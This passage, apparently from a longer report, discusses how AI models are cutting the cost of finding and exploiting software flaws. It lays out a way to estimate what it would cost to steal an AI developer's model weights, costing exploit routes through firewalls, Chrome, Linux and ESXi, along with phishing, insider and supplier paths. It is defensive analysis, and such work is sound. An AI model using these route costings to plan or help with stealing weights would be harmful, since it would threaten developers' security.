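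Xint also sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in making attacks look cheap. It picked the flaw, and a different one might have shown a smaller drop or remained out of reach. The trend is still more believable than the $4.24 figure, because the task stayed the same while the cost fell by 90% in about two months. The pace of change before July is less clear, because Xint dates the failed attempt to eight months ago but elsewhere describes the flaw as out of reach in May.

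### What changed across many products

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines the public records of all vulnerabilities and concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. New disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

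Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. The share rated above medium was therefore about 3% in both groups. Google thinks the pattern is largely because researchers often point their AI agents at critical systems. It also says that public records undercount AI's discoveries.

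According to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), the number of high-risk flaws did increase, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes this to more makers reporting such flaws and to some makers disclosing many at once. AI may have contributed to both.

Attacks increased less than disclosures did:

| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
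|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total | 10.5 | 18 |

The n-day figures are Google's totals minus its zero-day counts. They almost tripled, while zero-days rose by 38%. Most of the zero-day increase came from August, when Google counted 22. The other seven months averaged about 9.4, only slightly more than in 2025. The August count could be due to chance or the start of a steeper rise.

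Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and turn them into exploits. This fits Anthropic's results, in which the cheapest exploits were for publicly known flaws. In one case, an AI agent from the firm Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

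These figures don't support the idea that cheap discovery had led to a flood of zero-day attacks by August, but they can't rule out an increase in undetected attacks. Attackers never use most disclosed flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security company VulnCheck, which by the end of 2025 had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in 2026 and knew of attacks on only a handful, none of them zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure.

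### From a flaw to a usable attack

The amount a cheaper search saves depends on the search's share of the exploit's total cost. For example, a one-year project that costs $300,000 might include $180,000 for the search, $60,000 for writing the exploit and $60,000 for testing. These shares are an assumption, since no public source gives them. If AI makes the search 95% cheaper and changes nothing else, the project costs $129,000. If writing the exploit also becomes 95% cheaper, the total falls to $72,000, five-sixths of it for testing.

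Chaining flaws together was long the part of exploit writing that most needed an expert. Anthropic's researchers write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete chains was part of what worried them most. For one browser, it combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. With the researchers' help, it also built another exploit, a web page that gave an attacker deep access to the visitor's operating system.

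It did less well against some other targets. Carlini and colleagues report that it found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also found a hypervisor flaw that could crash the host machine, but failed to turn it into an escape. This is some evidence that a hypervisor escape remained expensive in April 2026, though later models might succeed.

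Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can repeat tedious steps cheaply. They expect defences that block an attack outright to hold up better. Mozilla found an example of such a block in the records of its own search. The model had often tried to escape the sandbox by a route researchers had used before, and a change to Firefox's design stopped it each time. A labour estimate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of defence. If most of an eighteen-month project is tedious work, its cost could fall quickly.

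Reliability is harder to judge from the published tests. Anthropic ran the Mythos exploits it described with all the usual defences switched on, but a government buyer also needs an exploit to work on the many versions and devices its targets use. AI could write a variant for each version more cheaply than Coruna's developers did, but somebody still has to obtain the devices and test the variants on them.

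Stealth may be the hardest part to automate. The tests described here counted an exploit as successful if it gained access, whether or not a victim would have noticed. If an exploit crashes one phone in fifty, the phone's maker may find the flaw through crash reports and fix it. Measuring the crash rate in advance takes repeated trials against realistic defences, and no published cost for AI-made exploits includes those trials.

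Exploits also need maintenance. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a guide to exploit pricing revised in April 2026, advises against developing an exploit that would cost more to maintain than it is likely to earn. If updates break an exploit four times a year and each repair takes 22 days at $150 an hour, maintenance costs about $106,000 a year. A model that could make each repair for $2,000 would cut this to $8,000. However, some updates remove the flaw altogether, leaving nothing to repair. This is a particular problem for chains, which stop working when any one of their exploits fails. If a chain has four exploits that each last six months on average and fail independently, it lasts six weeks on average.

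### Whether exploit prices will fall

Public evidence does not show whether the prices offensive buyers pay for exploits have changed since Mythos Preview. Crowdfense's highest phone prices were still the same in May 2026, but its list may be out of date. Williams signed his last known contract before any of these results, and changes to the Pwn2Own contest could explain its lower average prizes.

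People who expect prices to fall can point to the drop in production costs and the larger number of possible suppliers. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for remote code execution flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. If models let thousands of people do work that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought only the low hundreds could learn to do well, competition should push prices down.

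Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security tools. Pesoli and colleagues point out that such organisations are more likely to publish their successes than searches that found nothing. iPhone exploit chains that need no click have the highest advertised price, but nobody has published what it costs to have AI write one.

Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split, with unconfirmed reports becoming cheap while exploit chains that work in real operations keep a separate and much higher price. They base this partly on history. Automated testing tools made many flaws far cheaper to find from the 2010s onwards, but the prices of the best exploits rose because turning a crash into a reliable attack took much more work and makers kept strengthening their products.

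The comparison with older tools is weaker than it looks, because those tools found crashes and left a person to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview does both. Pesoli and colleagues also cite the $2,000 Firefox exploits, which ran without the browser's sandbox, to show how far AI was from producing a usable attack. Opus 4.6 wrote those exploits, and Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many in the same experiment a month later. Pesoli and colleagues have a stronger argument about stealth and upkeep, because there is still no public evidence that the cost of either has fallen much.

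Defenders' use of AI could also create a premium for rare exploits. Each fix may destroy somebody's exploit, and sellers whose exploits survive have fewer competitors. Suppose one of these sellers can now make a chain for $50,000 instead of $400,000, and an intelligence agency would pay up to $5 million for it. With no rival to undercut the seller, the price could stay in the millions. The prices on a broker's list would then stay the same, even though a state that makes its own exploits would pay only $50,000.

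## Estimating attack cost for an AI developer's software and setting a requirement

An outsider who wants to copy an AI developer's model weights has to get past several pieces of software. To estimate the cost, an analyst has to combine prices for different products into one figure, even though some of those prices are old and some are only advertised.

### The procedure

The estimate takes six steps:

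1. List the kinds of product that stand between an outsider and the weights, such as firewalls, browsers, operating systems and hypervisors. Work out which combinations of exploits would get someone all the way in. Each combination is a route.
2. Find a price range for each exploit and grade the evidence. It is strong if someone has recently sold such an exploit or claimed a reward for one, fair if a broker's offer names the product, and weak if the price covers a whole category.
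3. Add up the prices along each route.
4. Take the cheapest route, because a sensible attacker would.
5. Correct for markups, exploit lifespan and similar factors, using ranges.
6. Date the result.

In the fourth step, an analyst can only compare the routes they have thought of, and any route they missed might be cheaper. Even if every price were accurate, the total would therefore be an upper bound on the cost to break in, but a company that wants to promise a minimum level of security needs a lower bound.

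### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer keeps its weights on Linux virtual machines, which run on VMware's ESXi hypervisor. Its staff connect through a Fortinet firewall and use Chrome on Windows computers.

In Route A, the attacker gets through the firewall to an ordinary account on one virtual machine, gains full rights there, and breaks out into the host, which also runs the virtual machine that holds the weights. Route B begins when an employee opens a web page in Chrome. The attacker takes over the employee's computer, uses that person's administrator account on a virtual machine, and breaks out into the host in the same way. The prices are from Crowdfense's list.

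| Exploit | Evidence for the price | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, remote code execution | Weak (same price for seven makers) | $100,000 | – |
| Linux, privilege escalation | Fair | $100,000 | – |
| Chrome on a computer, full chain | Fair | – | $1.5 million |
| ESXi, escape to the host | Fair | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | | $700,000 | $2 million |

Route A is cheaper, so the first estimate is $700,000 as of December 2026. The true cost could be higher or lower, because the estimate rests on advertised offers. It would be an upper bound if an attacker could buy all three exploits at these prices and they worked together. Even then, it leaves out the step from the firewall to an account on a virtual machine, which might require no extra work or might add to the cost.

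The hypervisor escape makes up 71% of Route A, and its price has risen quickly before. Paganini (2019), in *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*, reports that Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for an ESXi escape in August 2017, later raised this to $200,000, and reached $500,000 in March 2019. With the other two prices unchanged, the estimate for Route A would have risen from $280,000 to $700,000 in nineteen months. Zerodium said it wanted to attract more researchers, so the increase is weak evidence of how much harder ESXi had become to break.

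### Markup and replacement

The few public accounts of contractors' markups put them at roughly 3 to 10 times, which raises the cost of Route A to between $2.1 million and $7 million for a government that buys through contractors. Other attackers can avoid the markup, so this range can't be used to estimate the least that a capable attacker would have to spend.

The attacker may also have to replace exploits that stop working. The replacement model multiplies the price by 1 + λT, where λ is the number of exploits lost per year and T is the number of years the attacker needs access.

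| Access needed | Exploits last 6.9 years on average | Exploits last six months on average |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $2.1–7.1 million | $2.5–8.2 million |
| One year | $2.4–8.0 million | $6.3–21 million |

A thief needs access only for as long as it takes to find and copy the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes in 30 days requires a steady 0.8 megabytes per second, which a busy company might not notice. If the developer installed hardware that limited outgoing data to a tenth of that rate, the copy would take ten months. With exploits that last six months, the estimated attack cost would rise from $2.5–8.2 million to $5.6–18.7 million, even though the software would be no harder to break.

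This allowance is probably too high for many attackers, because someone who has broken in once may leave another way to return and then not need to replace anything. The allowance therefore raises the estimate but does not make it a lower bound on the attacker's cost.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from $700,000 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | New total for Route A | Compared with $700,000 |
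|---|---|---|
| AI makes the Linux exploit for $1,280 | $601,000 | 0.86 times |
| ESXi escape costs $200,000, the 2026 contest payment | $400,000 | 0.57 times |
| Attacker needs a year of access, and exploits last six months | $2.1 million | 3 times |
| Attacker buys through contractors | $2.1–7 million | 3 to 10 times |
| Attacker already has the exploits and runs a 5% risk of losing them | $35,000 | 0.05 times |

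The choice of attacker affects the total most. A state with a stockpile might risk $35,000 worth of exploits on the theft, while a poorly connected government might pay $7 million, 200 times as much, for the same exploits against the same software. The two changes that concern the cost of the exploits themselves each move the total by less than half.

The $1,280 figure comes from a project OpenAI ran in mid-October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), AI agents identified 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Within 30 hours they had reproduced 1,724 of them, and they wrote 948 working privilege escalation exploits. The computing cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit. Crowdfense's offer is 78 times that per-exploit cost. These flaws were new, unlike those in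 Anthropic's cheap Linux tests, which were already public.

An attacker might not be able to match that cost. OpenAI used a model it had not yet released, the total excludes the cost of having researchers review the results, and a small run might cost more per exploit. But an attacker who spent $20,000 on a single exploit would still pay only a fifth of the list price. The saving for Route A is modest either way, because Linux accounts for only $100,000 of its total.

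AI makes a bigger difference to Route B. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security firm XBOW, built a full Chrome chain on Windows in six days in August, using AI agents and a model that anyone could buy access to. The AI charges were about $40,000, and six sixteen-hour days of his work at $250 an hour would add $24,000, for a total of about $64,000. With a $500,000 hypervisor escape, Route B would cost about $564,000, which is less than Route A would cost even with the cheap Linux exploit.

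That total understates what a newcomer would spend, because XBOW had been working on the problem since January and its first Chrome chain took two months. Dolan-Gavitt wrote that before AI models, a team of four would have needed about six to nine months. At $100 to $250 an hour, that is $400,000 to $1.5 million of labour. Crowdfense's 2024 price is at the top of that range, so it may have been a fair guide to production cost at the time. By August 2026, that price was more than twenty times what an experienced team had to spend.

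XBOW's and OpenAI's figures are measured costs, so they are better evidence of a ceiling on attack cost than any advertised price. But they apply to flaws that the makers have since fixed or are fixing, and the next flaws may be harder to find.

### Software with no quoted price

Much of the software an AI developer runs does not appear on any broker's price list. Examples include the cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines; the inference server, which runs the model for customers; and internal tools for tasks ranging from launching training runs to managing passwords.

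Contest prizes can stand in for some of the missing prices. For the May 2026 contest in Berlin, Zero Day Initiative offered $40,000 for each of several programs that run or serve models, including llama.cpp and Dynamo. It offered $60,000 for a breakout from containerd or Docker Engine, which run containers, and $100,000 for one from Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines. Contestants have won $40,000 for Dynamo and $50,000 for NVIDIA's container toolkit.

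These two results suggest a third route, Route C. Suppose the developer's customers can reach a Dynamo server that runs in a container. The server has to load the weights to run the model, so an attacker who takes over the server and then its host may not need to attack the firewall or ESXi. At contest prices, Route C costs $90,000. Brokers offer roughly 1.25 to 5 times the contest prize for comparable server software, hypervisors and operating systems, which would put Route C at $112,500 to $450,000, still below Route A's $700,000. If the developer's set-up resembles the contest's, $90,000 is a reasonable ceiling.

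A contest can also make a product look harder to break than it is. The Berlin rules for Megatron Bridge excluded two kinds of attack that a real intruder could try.

Nobody has offered a comparable prize for the scheduler, so the analyst has to estimate the cost from the labour required. If an expert charging $100 to $250 an hour would need one to three months to find and exploit a flaw, the cost would be $17,000 to $125,000. This estimate is a guess until someone attempts the attack.

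Attack cost is even harder to estimate for internal tools. Outsiders cannot easily search a program they have never seen, which may protect it for a while, but it also means that no outside researchers have reported its flaws. Once the source code leaks, an AI model can search it cheaply. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software, and attributed this partly to the industry's hurry. He added that nobody usually audits the built-in software of graphics processors, and that some common tools come with a warning against using them where security matters.

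Zero is the only safe minimum for the cost of attacking untested software. An analyst who wants a central estimate can use the labour figure, but should not add it to a total that the company presents as a minimum.

### Cheaper ways in

A stolen login can reduce the number of exploits an attacker needs. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past common forms of two-step login for $400 a month. A stolen staff login might replace the firewall exploit in Route A, and an administrator's login might also replace the Linux exploit, which would leave only the $500,000 escape. If the account can read the weights, the attacker needs no exploits. Hardware security keys block most phishing of this kind, so the saving depends on the developer's precautions.

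Surveys of real break-ins suggest that such substitutes are common. In 2025 figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues, the security company Mandiant found that intruders first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 33% of the cases where it could identify the method. Stolen credentials accounted for 16% and phishing for 14%. Most of the exploited flaws were probably not zero-days. Because an attacker may be able to use a stolen login, the upper limit on the cost of an attack is lower, in the worst case a few hundred dollars.

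N-days also lower the cost of an attack. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Exploiting such flaws is also becoming automated. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google and Mandiant found a system that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

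Slow updates help patient attackers most. If six serious firewall flaws become public each year, an attacker willing to wait two months will probably get a chance to use one before the developer installs the fix, and so won't need to budget $100,000 for a zero-day. That attacker needs to spend at most what the attack would cost on the day of the year when it is cheapest.

The cost of using an insider is harder to estimate. Nevo's example assumes that 50 employees can read the weights and that the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so there is almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With five employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. The calculation treats each person's honesty as independent, and the 98% is only an illustration, but it suggests that removing 45 people's access could improve security more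 than replacing the firewall. An insider who acts out of conviction may cost an outside attacker nothing, so no exploit price can serve as a minimum cost for stealing the weights.

An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach many of its customers at once. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in the company's software updates. Nevo said that about 18,000 organisations installed it and that the attackers chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. The attackers had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them. If such an attack cost $10 million, that would be $50,000 for each of 200 chosen victims, regardless of how much they had spent on their own firewalls.

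### Shared exploits, staff and detection

Exploits can serve many victims too. TrendAI mentions campaigns in which attackers used a single exploit for a firewall or similar device against hundreds of organisations worldwide. Spread over 200 victims, a $100,000 firewall exploit costs $500 each. Suppose an attacker also uses the Linux exploit 50 times and the hypervisor escape ten times. This developer's share of the cost is then

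$500 + $2,000 + $50,000 = $52,500.

The attacker still needs $700,000 before the first attack, so someone with only $52,500 could not carry it out. The lower figure is the most that the theft adds to the costs of an attacker who already has other targets. A developer that compares $700,000 with the value of its own model would be assuming that the attacker recovers none of the exploits' cost by stealing data from others.

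Other costs push the total up. If four people work on the theft for six months at $150 an hour, their labour costs $600,000. With the exploits, one attempt at Route A costs $1.3 million. If the developer detects half of all attempts and each detection exposes all three exploits, the average cost of a successful theft is

$1.3 million ÷ 0.5 = $2.6 million.

If a failed attempt exposed only the firewall exploit, the average would be about $2 million. Detection therefore matters more than exploit lifespan for a thief who needs only a month. The developer has some control over detection because it can watch its own network more closely, though it can't improve VMware's code.

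Because of these costs, the whole operation can cost more than the exploits. It can also cost less, since a thief with an administrator's password might need only one person for a week.

### Comparing the estimate with attackers' budgets

RAND sorts operations into five operational capacity levels, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top priorities of the most capable states (OC5). Each level has an approximate budget per operation.

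| Level | People and time | Budget | What Route A would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Too expensive |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Too expensive |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Affordable at list price, but not with the markup |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Affordable for a month, even with the markup |
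| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is public, several years | $1 billion | Affordable in every case |

The budgets and the labour estimates do not quite match. At $100 an hour, 100 people cost $20 million a year, twice the OC4 budget, so the budget must leave out most of their pay or assume much lower wages. An analyst can compare the budget with the price of exploits, but adding staff costs to Route A first would charge the attacker for staff already included in the OC4 definition.

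OC3 also includes insiders, who may have very little money. A developer that took "$1 million" as the minimum needed to threaten it at this level would overlook them. At OC4, the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year, so they can spread the cost of an exploit over many targets. For both reasons, the last column of the table makes a developer look safer than it is.

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and combined their judgements of how feasible each method of attack was for each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. It did not add up exploit prices to decide what each level can do. The study treats finding or buying individual zero-days separately from having access to them in bulk. It prices a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million but gives no price for bulk access.

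The difference matters because a second layer of defence may stop someone with two zero-days but not someone with 50. A state can collect zero-days without buying any. Chinese rules require researchers to report new flaws to the government, and Nevo said the government passes them on to its hackers. He added that a capable attacker could also break into the channels people use to report flaws to software makers. The experts disagreed about how feasible bulk access was.

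RAND says it is common to judge a system by the cost of attacking it, such as an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop a Chrome exploit. It warns that states reuse what they have built, so one more attack costs them much less than the full amount. This is a direct objection to using Route A's total against OC4 or OC5.

RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of research ideas and methods. It keeps the same price range for individual zero-days, although by then Crowdfense's top offer was $7 million. Its list of 44 attack methods has no separate entry for zero-days in bulk, but it builds on the 2024 study, so the omission need not mean that the researchers think the threat has gone. Their experts judged exposed passwords, configuration mistakes and compromised software suppliers to be feasible even for OC1, with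 its budget of $1,000. Ideas leak more easily than a file of several terabytes, but the same weaknesses could help someone trying to steal the weights.

### Whether anyone sets requirements this way

There is no well-known example of an AI developer, a standard or a government that sets a security requirement from exploit prices. Some developers or governments may do so privately, and Panton has previously recommended the idea to the US Defense Department.

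Public security requirements usually specify the type of attacker to defend against or the measures to take. RAND notes that AI companies' voluntary safety policies often define their levels by the kind of attacker a model should withstand. RAND defines its own five security levels the same way and recommends measures for each. It recommends a bug bounty at the second level and adds attack exercises by an elite outside team with "substantial funding" at the third, but it does not say how large a reward or budget would be enough.

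The closest public work by an AI developer may be OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes the company's Linux project and includes a cost analysis and a discussion of what defenders can learn from exploit costs. OpenAI measured what it spent to make exploits for one product, which is more useful than a broker's offer, but it did not measure the cost of getting through a company's whole set of defences.

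### A sample requirement

A developer that wanted to try could write something like this:

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Remote theft of the model's weights through software flaws in the production cluster, as configured on December 1, 2026. Separate requirements cover stolen credentials, insiders and suppliers. |
| Threshold | The cheapest known route must cost at least $1 million. |
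| Evidence | For each product, use the lowest amount for which anyone has made, sold or demonstrated a suitable exploit in the past 12 months. Ignore advertised offers. Count a product with no such evidence as $0. |
| Expiry date | March 1, 2027 |
| Triggers for review | Someone demonstrates a cheaper exploit. A new AI model halves the cost of making one. The developer adds a product that creates a new route. A serious flaw stays unfixed for more than seven days. An intruder gets past any layer. |

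The $1 million threshold matches RAND's budget for OC3. The expiry date is three months because the evidence is changing quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled between January and August 2026. If the cost of making an exploit halved every three months, a system that just met the $1 million threshold in December would cost $500,000 to attack by March and $62,500 by the following December.

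The invented developer would fail the requirement. Route A would cost an attacker about $201,000 ($0 for the firewall, $1,280 for Linux and $200,000 for ESXi). Route B would cost $264,000. Route C would be the cheapest at $90,000, less than a tenth of the threshold.

The developer could block Route C by moving its inference servers into separate virtual machines. Route A would then be the cheapest, and raising its cost to $1 million would take four more barriers that are each as expensive to break as ESXi. No company would build that many. A threshold this high may be out of reach for ordinary software, and the developer would do better to limit outgoing data or reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights, although exploit prices don't measure the benefit of either.

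Passing would show only that nobody is known to have built a route for under $1 million in the past year. The result is still an upper bound on attack cost, though a high one, and an attacker with a secret, cheaper method would be unaffected.

### How a developer could game it

The easiest way to pass is to change the evidence rule. Using Crowdfense's advertised prices and a markup of three, Route A costs $2.1 million, which is comfortably above the threshold. Under the sample rule, the estimated cost of attacking the same system is $90,000. A manager under pressure to launch a model would have a strong reason to prefer the first method, and could defend it by pointing out that governments do pay markups.

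A developer could also raise its estimate by choosing products with higher prizes. The Berlin contest offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, $150,000 for ESXi and $250,000 for a version of Microsoft's Hyper-V. Switching from KVM to Hyper-V would add $200,000 to an estimate based on these prizes, though the prizes are weak evidence that Hyper-V is five times harder to break. The developer could get the same increase by keeping KVM and citing Google's programme, which offered $250,000 for a KVM escape. The sample rule therefore ignores offers and takes the lowest figure.

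Extra layers can raise the estimated attack cost without adding much protection. Three firewalls from different makers would add $300,000 at list price, but one stolen password might open all of them. Summing the prices is valid only if an attacker has to defeat each layer separately.

A developer could also abuse the requirement's scope. The sample requirement leaves stolen credentials, insiders and suppliers to other requirements, which is reasonable only if those requirements exist and are enforced. Otherwise, a developer could announce that stealing its model costs $1 million when a phishing email would be enough. It could also leave a new internal tool off its list of products, or discourage outside testing so that no cheap exploit is found. Counting untested software as zero reduces the incentive to discourage testing, because the developer then needs tests to get any credit.

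An outside reviewer with access to the real configuration could catch many of these tricks. The reviewer should choose the routes and the evidence, because those choices leave far more room for manipulation than the arithmetic does.

### A standing reward for the developer's own system

Instead of using broker prices, the developer could pay people to attack a copy of its system. It would build a small cluster with the same products, settings and monitoring as the real one, store a worthless file in place of the weights, and offer $1 million to anyone who copied the file. This would apply Schechter's proposal to a whole configuration. The attacks would test the scheduler and the internal tools, which no broker lists, and show whether exploits for different products work together.

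A successful claim would mean that the configuration costs at most about $1 million to break, provided the finder expected to make a profit. Google paid its maximum reward of $250,000 for XBOW's Chrome chain, but XBOW recorded $40,000 in AI charges. A developer could make payment conditional on winners disclosing their hours and computing costs, which can reveal more than the reward alone.

An unclaimed reward would be much weaker evidence. Someone with all three exploits for Route A could try to sell them to Crowdfense for up to $700,000, so a smaller reward would attract few people who wanted only money. Even $1 million might not be enough, since someone who spends $200,000 on an attempt with a one-in-eight chance of winning needs a $1.6 million reward to break even on average.

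A large developer could afford the reward. Three claims a year would cost $3 million, while RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer would have to report flaws in other companies' products to their makers and would need rules to stop a winner from selling the same exploits elsewhere. It could not ethically invite strangers to bribe or threaten its staff, so the test would leave out some of the cheapest ways to attack.

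The developer would learn more from failed attacks if it paid a few skilled teams for their time. It might give three outside teams $200,000 each, access to the design and source code, and a bonus for success. Unlike with the payments for negative results that Ozment rejected, the developer could check this work, because the teams would use its machines, which would record their activity. If all three failed, the developer would know that $600,000 of skilled work on a known configuration, over known dates, had not been enough. It would still have to repeat the exercise when the next AI model came out.
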